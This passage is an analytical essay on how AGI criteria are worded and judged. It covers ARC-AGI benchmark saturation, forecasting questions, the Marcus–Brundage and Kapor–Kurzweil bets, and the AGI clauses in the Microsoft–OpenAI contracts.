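*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC benchmarks, found that AI systems scored below 20% on the first version for five years. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version in March 2025, public reasoning systems scored in single digits. Less than sixteen months later, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Scores on the third version rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months.

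Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends on the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard-harness scores for several newer models, and the Foundation's results page lists higher scores for the same models.

| Model | Highest listed score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

These models differ little in the first column, but in the second they span 31 points and rank in a different order. The benchmark can therefore still rank models after it has stopped being a useful pass mark for them.

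Saturation is a nuisance for a leaderboard, which has to keep distinguishing between models. When a test is chosen in advance as evidence of general intelligence, some system is supposed to pass it eventually. The problems are that models may pass because they have seen the questions, or pass so early that nobody trusts the test any more. Not all methods of making a test last solve both problems.

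### Private questions and fresh ones

Keeping questions private stops models from memorising the answers. It works less well if the private questions closely resemble public ones, because a company can train its model on millions of similar examples. The Foundation suspects this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on the second, the model correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. The Foundation therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

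Testing a commercial model also means sending it the questions, so they can leak over time. The Foundation requires companies not to keep the questions, and it watches for suspicious changes in the gap between public and semi-private scores. Interpreting that gap requires knowing which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* described the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but the current testing policy describes them as harder. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the earlier description.

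A commitment can go further and fix the *procedure* for writing questions, so that nobody writes the questions themselves until the model is finished. Much of the Foundation's procedure is specific enough to reuse:

- Ten members of the public try each game, and at least two must finish it.
- Random play must not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts.
- If one program can solve two games and is less than half as long as two separate programs, the games are too similar.

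Paying 486 testers $115 to $140 each would cost about $56,000 to $68,000 if each came once, not much more than the most expensive Astra run. Thinking of new games was often the hardest part. Whoever writes the new set also has to show it is as hard as the old one, for example by giving both sets to the same people and to an older model that hasn't changed since.

Private and fresh questions make a pass more believable, but they can't stop models from improving. ARC-AGI-3 used private games from the start and still saturated in six months.

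### Putting many tests on one scale

A linked scale lets new tests replace saturated ones without changing the pass mark. It works like chess ratings, which let us compare two players who have never met because both have played the same opponents.

In a simple version, each model has an ability, each test has a difficulty, and the expected score depends only on the difference between them. If the two are equal, the model scores 50%. If its ability is 2 points higher, it scores 88%, and if it is 4 points higher, 98%. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 88% on it, so A's ability is 2. A then scores 27% on a new test, so the new test's difficulty is 3, 1 point above A's ability. Model B scores close to 100% on the old test but 73% on the new one, so its ability is 4. Someone who had years earlier set the pass mark at an ability of 4 could now apply it to B, even though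 the old test can no longer measure B accurately.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks in a single scale. Pixel Magazine reports that the index ranked Astra first among the models it covers, with 169 points. But Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its own index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 fewer than Fable 5.1. A commitment would therefore have to name the index. It would also have to fix the version, since Artificial Analysis released a revised index the day after those results. An index score also has no obvious meaning for AGI unless people take some of the same tests and are placed on the scale, and like any average, it can hide a missing ability.

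### Judges who invent the task

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that has no fixed set of questions. The test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video calls. A judge designs several days of work that neither the AI nor the professional knows about in advance. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and respond to feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

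Companies can't train on a task that doesn't exist yet, and Ng's test covers learning on the job, which most benchmarks leave out. The test is also closer to what most people think AGI means. But Ng doesn't specify how many jobs the AI must do or who chooses them. A sceptical judge who knows that a model is bad at music could ask for a week of transcription, just as a supporter could pick the most favourable of five tests. Drawing occupations at random from an official list would prevent this.

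The number of trials also matters. Suppose an AI is exactly as good as the professionals and has an even chance of winning each comparison. If it has to win at least 10 out of 20, it will fail 41% of the time. More trials would allow a fairer rule, but each one takes several days of a professional's time as well as a judge's.

### When nobody can write a harder test

Chollet has proposed a stopping rule for the whole ARC-AGI series. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This helps explain why the Foundation replaces each benchmark that models beat. It is searching for a remaining gap, though this can look like moving the goalposts, and it should stop when there is no gap left to find.

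Nobody can prove that there are no tasks ordinary people can do and a model can't. People may have failed to find one only because they stopped looking or weren't clever enough. The criterion therefore has to specify how hard people must search. For example, a sponsor could offer $1 million to anyone who, within six months, produces 20 new tasks that at least eight out of ten ordinary adults can do and a named model can't. The model would meet the criterion if nobody won. Toby Walsh, who expects people to find things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, could enter.

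Another option is to test the model on 300 new games made with the Foundation's procedure. If the model failed none of them, its failure rate on games of that kind would probably be below 1%. This test is cheaper to arrange than an open contest, but it doesn't measure performance on other kinds of task.

Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. This version will show whether the Foundation is keeping to Chollet's rule. If ordinary people can do the tasks and AI can't, there is still a gap between them. If most people can't do them either, a model's failure would no longer count against calling it AGI by Chollet's criterion, though the tasks may be an excellent test of invention.

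## Wording criteria that can be judged years later: bets and forecasting questions

ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months as a test that leading models couldn't pass. Bets and forecasting questions need criteria that people can still apply five or ten years later, and in one case 27 years later. Several are now old enough to show how different kinds of wording age.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

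Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wrote one of the best-known criteria for Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts. The question opened on 18 January 2020, and about 1,800 people have forecast an answer. It resolves when one system can do four things that a typical graduate would find easy:

1. Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots.
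2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense through pronouns. (In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", what is too big?)
3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data.
4. Learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

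The system also has to be "unified". As Matuschak quotes the rule, it should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude four specialised programs combined into one.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work, counted three of the four parts as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, leaving only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and the question requires one model to do all four. A newer model could easily match the old scores on schemas and mathematics, but some of the other conditions have become outdated.

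In 2020, the limit of ten SAT papers in a system's training data separated reasoning from memory. But the training data of a model trained on much of the public internet probably includes more than ten, and outsiders can't check. Taken literally, the rule disqualifies most leading models, however good they are at mathematics.

The Loebner Prize hasn't run since 2019. Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* in September 2021 and closed it as "ambiguous" a month later. Anthony's question can still be resolved because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the prize. Metaculus's administrators took this to require well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, since past Loebner judges had asked contestants Winograd schemas. The students and online recruits who mistook GPT-4.5 for a person mostly made small talk, so Mollick's third pass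 is doubtful too.

Montezuma's Revenge was a sensible choice in 2020, because game-playing programs then learned from the points they scored, and this game awards few until the player has done a long series of things right. Today's models have been trained on walkthroughs, so finishing the game would be weaker evidence that they can explore. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can learn an unfamiliar game, but those games are turn-based, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. The question was still open in late October 2026, but the reasons it remained open are little evidence about whether current models are weakly general.

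### The stricter question

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a harder standard in August of the same year. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, gives the criteria. A single system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask it;
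- control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer.

Even the exam scores, which nobody has to interpret, depend on a correct answer key. If 30% of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a model that answered every question in that subject correctly would score 70% and fail the whole criterion.

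The Ferrari is an odd basis for a definition of AGI, though the words "or the equivalent" help. Progress towards assembling one has been fast. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes a test in which Anthropic's models tried to make a four-legged robot do a series of tasks. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of them, and people working with AI help needed 181 minutes. In May 2026 Opus 4.7 did all but one by itself in under ten minutes. It failed to reposition a ball, though, and assembling a model car requires placing many small parts precisely.

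The question can resolve in three ways: a demonstration of all four abilities, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system has them, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts he chooses. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" wouldn't qualify as such a statement because it doesn't say that Astra has the four abilities. The second route means a company doesn't have to build the Ferrari, but it also lets the company decide the outcome with its own claim.

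### How the forecasts moved

The table gives the median forecast for each question on various dates. The figure for March 2026 comes from Longterm Wiki, which saves copies of the pages it cites.

| Date of forecast | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| March 2025 | 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 June 2025 | February 2027 | – | Metaculus |
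| 5 September 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 13 October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | Barnett |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

In June 2025 forecasters expected to wait 19 months for weakly general AI. A year later, despite rapid progress, they expected to wait 24 months. Some had probably noticed that nobody was rushing to test a system on Montezuma's Revenge, which the question requires, and were predicting when the question would resolve more than when a capable system would exist. That can't be the whole explanation, because the forecast for general AI also slipped by more than three years during 2025, and that question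 doesn't involve the game.

Both dates moved much closer between June and October 2026, the period in which Astra came out. By December the median for general AI was 15 April 2030, eleven days later than in February 2025. Comparing only those two forecasts would hide the movement in between.

In the October forecast for weakly general AI, forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates before 23 September 2026, although that day had already passed and the question was still open. Some may have forgotten to update their forecasts. Others may have expected the question to resolve to a past date, since Anthony's rules date the achievement from the first public description of the system, however long it takes to confirm that the system qualifies.

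### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by that date. In short, they are:

- *Four for ordinary adults:* follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write an obituary as good as those in the *New York Times* without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within hours.
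- *Two for experts:* write a persuasive legal brief without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- *Four for the most capable people:* write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus staked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000. By ordinary betting logic, Brundage should be at least 91% sure of winning, while Marcus needs to be only 9% sure. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, the 54 people who had forecast the result by January 2025 gave Marcus an 83% chance. Both men promised to donate their stake whatever the result, and the winner chooses the charities.

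The pass mark is higher than it looks. A system that did everything on the ordinary and expert lists would have six passes and still need two of the four hardest tasks. Few people could do even one of those four. Brundage could therefore lose even if AI matched most professionals at most mental work, and his loss would be weak evidence on whether AGI existed by a definition based on typical human ability.

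Four of the tasks come from an earlier offer. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, describe five conditions that Marcus drew up with Ernest Davis after Musk predicted AGI by 2029. The conditions covered films, novels, code, proofs and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a system had to meet at least three to be called AGI. Musk never replied. A system that managed only the films, novels and proofs would reach the 2022 minimum but have only three of the eight passes needed in the later bet. Marcus agreed the new terms openly and in advance, so he didn't change the criteria in response to a result, but an honest report on such a system should give both verdicts.

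Under the terms of Marcus and Brundage's bet, a task counts if AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems are not. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, with "broad discretion" and months to deliberate if needed.

They softened the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The original wording covered "arbitrary" proofs, which might depend on a long chain of other results that nobody had yet put into computer-checkable form. The new test uses 20 papers from different fields, whose proofs rely only on material already in formal libraries or in a limited number of extra pages. That limit is still "TBA". The system has to get all 20 papers right, so one that succeeded with 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time.

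### Has AI really done none of them?

*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's 2025 prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. No panel has ruled on any task, so no official ruling contradicts him, but the evidence about what AI can do is less favourable to him.

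The proofs are the clearest case. Astra helped formalise and verify the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed in September, a much larger job than translating a typical published argument. A system that can do this could probably pass the 20-paper test, or come close, but nobody appears to have run that test.

ARC Prize provides strong evidence on new video games, since Astra worked out games that came with no explanation and usually needed fewer actions than people. But the bet requires "almost any" game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published two months before Astra came out, reports that AI struggled to learn a complex board game from experience. A bettor on Manifold cites another games benchmark on which people scored 84% and the best model, an older one, scored 21%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red for the first time in May,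 after about 112,000 steps. Judges could settle this task by testing the AI on 20 newly released games chosen at random.

Programming is harder to judge. Clark reported in July that AI systems were completing programming tasks that take people a week, so writing 10,000 lines is no longer an obstacle. The requirement that the code be bug-free may still be one, because testing can find bugs but can't prove that none are left. Few human programmers would meet that requirement either.

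Astra made up answers 4.2% of the time on OpenAI's own test, which suggests it might also invent facts in obituaries. If each of 30 facts in an obituary carried that risk independently, only 28% of obituaries would be free of inventions. A model working from good documents should do better. There seems to be no published test that matches the terms for the films, novels and legal briefs, so "none" may only mean that nobody has checked.

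OpenAI says that Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. "Helped" falls short of the bet's "little or no human involvement", but OpenAI credits the Navier–Stokes proof to an internal model. However, the discovery task requires a "scientific" discovery of Nobel calibre, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. If the judges eventually passed AI on all six ordinary and expert tasks and on the proofs, Brundage would have seven passes. Unless AI also wrote a great book or screenplay, $22,000 would go to one man's charities or the other's depending on whether the judges counted mathematics as a science.

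### The 27-year Turing test bet

Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil have bet $20,000 on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil 2002, *Bet 1*). The bet predates both Metaculus questions by 18 years. Kapor says a computer won't pass, and the money goes to charity.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. Each man appoints himself or a representative to a committee, and the two members choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three people for the computer to compete with. Every judge chats by text with all four contestants for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

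1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. When the judges rank the contestants by how human they seem, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second condition is surprisingly strict. If the judges couldn't tell the computer from a person, it would be no more likely than the human contestants to finish in the top two, so it would fail half the time, or somewhat less often because ties count in its favour.

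A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. If it has an even chance of passing each of three trials, it will pass at least one 88% of the time, at least two 50% of the time and all three 13% of the time. The committee will have to set the required number, preferably before it sees any votes.

Other parts have aged well. The human contestants may not use machine intelligence, inside or outside their heads, which must have seemed a remote concern in 2002. Without that rule, a contestant in 2029 could get help from the same model that the computer runs. The rules also allow amendments only when a rule is inconsistent, contradicts Turing's intent, is unfair or can't be carried out.

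Kurzweil turned down a chance to claim a win in 2014. Others had announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, but he found the chatbot lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

In October 2025, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave him an 85% chance of winning. Yet the median forecast date for passing a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, which sounds much like the one in the bet, was May 2029, implying only a little over a 50% chance by the end of that year. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap, but it also suggests that forecasts can differ considerably between wordings that look almost equivalent.

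### Exact wording or discretion

Exact wording lets strangers agree on a verdict, but a system can satisfy it without having the ability it was supposed to measure. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *None of these indicators actually imply…*, describes how this could happen with Anthony's question. Someone could train GPT-5 further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The resulting single network could talk about all of them, so it would count as "unified", but the extra training might make it worse at everything else. The stricter question may have a similar weakness. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of bettors gave a 76% chance that whatever resolves it won't be general enough for the market's author to call AGI.

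Discretion lets a judge reject that kind of pass, but then the participants have to trust the judge. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve "yes" if industry experts agreed that this had happened. One bettor wanted to take part but couldn't accept this rule because they considered industry experts biased. Marcus and Brundage avoid some of this trouble because they must agree on the judges. However, their announcement named none, and agreeing will be harder once each man can guess how a particular judge would vote.

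The wager between Kapor and Kurzweil combines the two approaches better than the others do. It sets the length of the interviews, the number of judges and the pass mark, and leaves equipment and precautions against cheating to the committee. It also states a purpose for the committee to follow, so the committee can repair a broken rule without inventing a new test. A similar clause in Anthony's question could have allowed an exam that no model had seen to replace the limit on SAT papers.

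### Feats that nobody has tried

A bet can also resolve incorrectly because nobody has demonstrated something that AI can do. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would reach at most one milestone on a list by the end of 2025. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them expected to lose unless "something weird" happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the chosen benchmarks. They would then have won because researchers had lost interest.

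One remedy is to bet on the ability itself. Marcus and Brundage tell their judges not to rule out a task just because no system has attempted it, perhaps for lack of commercial value. This is fair, but it means judges must estimate what a system could do instead of observing what it did. A bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad ran into the same difficulty. Bettors on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* debated whether it was enough for the "technical capability" to exist by the end of 2025, and whether a new model could qualify by taking an old exam it hadn't seen.

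Partial payment makes such estimates less contentious. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* proposed that, without a clear result, the market should resolve to its creator's confidence that an existing AI could out-forecast the community with four months of one engineer's time. If he were 70% confident, a "yes" bet would pay 70% of its full value. A small change in his confidence would then change the payout only slightly, though bettors would still depend on his judgement.

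It is usually better to schedule an attempt. Kapor and Kurzweil's rules set a final session in 2029, so the bet can't expire because nobody held the test. Kurzweil may also call earlier sessions if he raises the money, and whoever calls a session chooses the computer. This matters because a sceptic has little reason to prepare a model well, and preparation can affect the result. GPT-4.5 fooled far more judges when experimenters gave it a persona.

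## Attaching money to the criterion: AGI clauses in contracts

Marcus and Brundage will lose little if their judges get a verdict wrong, because the stakes are small and go to charity either way. Microsoft and OpenAI had much more to lose. Under their contract, from 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would shrink or end once OpenAI had built AGI. By the end of that period, a share of OpenAI's revenue also depended on whether it had built AGI.

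The companies changed the terms several times and kept many of them confidential. The table separates what they announced from what emerged through the press or in court.

| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What would follow | What the companies announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft loses access to later technology | That the licence covered "pre-AGI" technology |
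| 2023 | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Unclear | Probably the same | Nothing about this test |
| October 2025 | Not announced | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue sharing, exclusive rights and access to research end | The main terms, but neither the definition nor the panel's members |
| April 2026 | No longer relevant | Nobody | Nothing | The new terms, but not the size of a cap on payments |

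### A judge but no test

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its computing. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. The 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

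This is the definition in OpenAI's charter, except that "systems" has become "a system". If one model outperforms people at 30% of work and a second model at a different 30%, together they cover 60%, which might satisfy the charter but not the contract. Otherwise the definition leaves open everything that Ana and Ben argued about.

The contract instead gave OpenAI's board the sole authority to declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft could then keep the models it already had but risked losing any later ones, and it could not use OpenAI's research to build AGI itself.

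Microsoft accepted this because its executives weren't expecting AGI. The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* reports that industry insiders considered AGI a fantasy in 2019. GeekWire found a 2018 email, made public in the lawsuit, in which Harry Shum, then Microsoft's head of AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". The chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected Microsoft to earn most of its money from its cloud business, Azure, if OpenAI succeeded.

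OpenAI's founders expected AGI, but they wrote about it as a single thing that everyone would recognise. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists a 2017 email in which Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever worried that Musk could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". A 2018 document for investors warned that it would be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". People who think of AGI this way will take care over who controls it but may see no need to specify how to detect it.

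An early declaration would have let OpenAI keep its newest technology or license it to someone else. But it would also have angered Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's money and computers and went on to invest another $12 billion. A late declaration suited Microsoft, which received new models in the meantime. In those years, OpenAI's need for money probably did more than the contract's wording to discourage a premature declaration.

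### The $100 billion test

In 2023, when Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in OpenAI, the companies reportedly added a threshold known as "sufficient AGI". Willison quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The Information based its report on documents that OpenAI had given investors.

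TechRepublic describes the clause differently, with Microsoft at risk of being cut off once OpenAI's board declared AGI *or* the technology reached a profit threshold. Under that reading, the board could cut Microsoft off whenever it judged that AGI had arrived. If profit was instead a requirement, the board could not do so until the technology reached the threshold.

A third possibility is that the board could declare AGI at any time, but Microsoft's rights ended only at "sufficient AGI". That would fit what Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said in court, which was that the 2023 terms gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Molo was arguing that Microsoft had gained too much control, so he had a reason to describe its rights broadly.

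A profit test has the advantage that accountants can calculate profits, auditors can check them, and nobody has to decide whether nursing counts as economically valuable work. But the reported test depended on whether OpenAI's systems *could* generate the money, so it also required a forecast. Suppose a new model makes a $10 billion profit in its first year. If it repeats that for ten years, it reaches $100 billion. If competition halves its profit every year, it will never make more than $20 billion in total. Microsoft and OpenAI could agree on every figure in the accounts and still disagree about whether the model was AGI.

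Counting only profits already earned would fix this, but the verdict would come later. The larger problem, which no accounting rule can fix, is that profit doesn't reliably indicate general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, as Hendrycks and colleagues' example of the iPhone shows. An AGI could also earn very little. Suppose it did $1 trillion worth of work a year, but rivals sold similar systems and OpenAI could keep only 1% as profit. It would take ten years to earn $100 billion. If OpenAI gave the system away, as an organisation with a mission to benefit humanity might, the system would never earn that much.

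The $100 billion makes more sense as a measure of what OpenAI owed its investors. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in planning documents from early 2023, aimed for a return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion. Luciano-Adams adds that this target would rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. Four increases would bring it to $191 billion before inflation. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, put the amount needed to repay every investor at $275 billion.

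If the AGI threshold followed these entitlements, it would have risen too. A system able to earn $120 billion would have met the original $100 billion threshold, but not the threshold after one 20% increase plus any inflation. Letting investors recover their money before they lose their rights is a reasonable commercial term, but calling that point "AGI" made a repayment schedule look like a scientific finding.

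The profit test made an early declaration of AGI less of a threat to Microsoft, at least if profit was a requirement. OpenAI gave up some of its freedom to declare AGI and got $10 billion.

### The paper that OpenAI didn't publish

By 2025 both companies took the clause seriously. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, and a Microsoft executive testified, according to GeekWire, that Microsoft's approval rights covered that change. OpenAI, in turn, could threaten to declare AGI. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* collects press reports from that period. The *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause and considering walking away, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had considered invoking it based on an AI coding agent.

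The same article summarises WIRED's account of an internal OpenAI paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which set out stages of AI progress. The paper seemed nearly finished in late 2024, when OpenAI had hired a copy editor and was preparing images for a blog post. But several anonymous sources told WIRED that people inside the company cited the Microsoft partnership as one reason to hold it back. The paper made specific claims about future AI capabilities, which could have complicated a later declaration of AGI.

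OpenAI's list of stages from July 2024 puts agents at stage 3 of 5, and The Decoder equated the charter's definition of AGI with stage 5. If OpenAI had published a detailed version of the list and then declared AGI because of a coding agent, Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted it to argue that the agent was two stages short.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsay McCallum, told WIRED that it was "not accurate to suggest we held off" to protect the Microsoft partnership. Another source said the paper had fallen short of technical standards. These accounts could all be partly true, since a company can have several reasons for shelving a paper. McCallum's denial also doesn't address whether OpenAI wanted to keep a bargaining advantage over Microsoft, which is different from protecting the partnership. But the claim about motive depends on anonymous sources, so it would be unfair to treat it as established.

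The incentive exists regardless of what happened to this paper. Once a company can make money by declaring AGI, every precise statement about AGI that it publishes restricts when it can make that declaration. So its researchers are freest to define AGI before anyone signs a contract that uses the term.

### The expert panel of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025), in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. It also set out what would then happen:

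- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure would no longer be the only cloud through which developers could reach OpenAI's models.
- Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and to models meant only for internal use. This access would otherwise last through 2030.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

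In 2019 OpenAI had offered to license only its pre-AGI technology, but the last term let Microsoft sell products based on AGI itself for several years. If Molo was right about the 2023 terms, that change had come earlier. By October 2025 the clause mostly determined how the two companies would divide their income.

Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at about 20%. If OpenAI took in $50 billion a year, getting AGI verified a year earlier would save it $10 billion. Microsoft would lose that revenue but recover roughly $2.7 billion through the value of its 27% or so stake in OpenAI, for a net loss of about $7.3 billion. The stake therefore reduced the conflict of interest between the two companies by only about a quarter.

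The panel needed a standard of proof as well as a definition. In the earlier formula, the right pass mark depends on how bad each mistake is. Here the panel would wrongly give $10 billion to OpenAI if it declared AGI falsely, or to Microsoft if it missed a real AGI. If these mistakes are equally bad, the panel should verify AGI whenever the claim is more likely true than false. Courts generally use the same standard in disputes over money between companies.

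A panel that only checks declarations can stop OpenAI from making one too early but can't force it to make one. OpenAI had a reason to delay. The October terms let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but limited the computing power behind its models if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration. A declaration would presumably have lifted those limits and helped a competitor. Keeping the limits was probably worth less to OpenAI than the revenue share, but an agreement meant to be fair to both sides should have let Microsoft call in the panel too.

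The two chief executives' public remarks matched their companies' interests. Reuters reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", although people hadn't really noticed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was a world economy growing at 10%. Both men may have been sincere, but under the October terms Altman's view would have ended the payments to Microsoft, while Nadella's would have continued them for a long time.

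Nadella's benchmark of 10% annual growth would make a clear trigger. Statisticians publish growth figures independently of the contract, and neither company could easily change them. But at that rate the world economy would double in a little over seven years, which would require factories, power stations and laws to keep pace with the software. A system could outperform people at most work for years before the growth figures reflected it.

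Altman's remark on a podcast that OpenAI had built AGI also shows why a formal procedure is useful. The remark changed nobody's rights, whereas a formal declaration would have gone to experts with the power to reject it. OpenAI never announced such a declaration.

### Amazon's reported condition

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new investors and partners, including Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same day, states that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". The companies had never published the definition, so outsiders could not tell from the statement what it was.

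*Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Reuters, citing The Information, says a large part of that investment could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Microsoft's terms already let OpenAI save money by declaring AGI, and if that is right, a declaration could also bring in money from Amazon.

This condition is much safer than Microsoft's because a stock listing would also satisfy it. Nobody can seriously dispute whether a company's shares trade on an exchange, so the meaning of AGI would matter only if OpenAI stayed private. In that case, if Amazon's contract used its own definition and its own judge, OpenAI could have achieved AGI under one contract but not the other.

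It is doubtful that the AGI condition still applies. Foley described the investment in April without mentioning one. In September, Brockman said that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger. Taken literally, that covers Amazon as well as Microsoft, but he may have meant only the old Microsoft agreement. Altman had told CNBC after the funding deal that OpenAI no longer signs deals that stop at AGI, because he expects it soon, but that would not rule out a payment that starts at AGI.

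### Two months later, no clause

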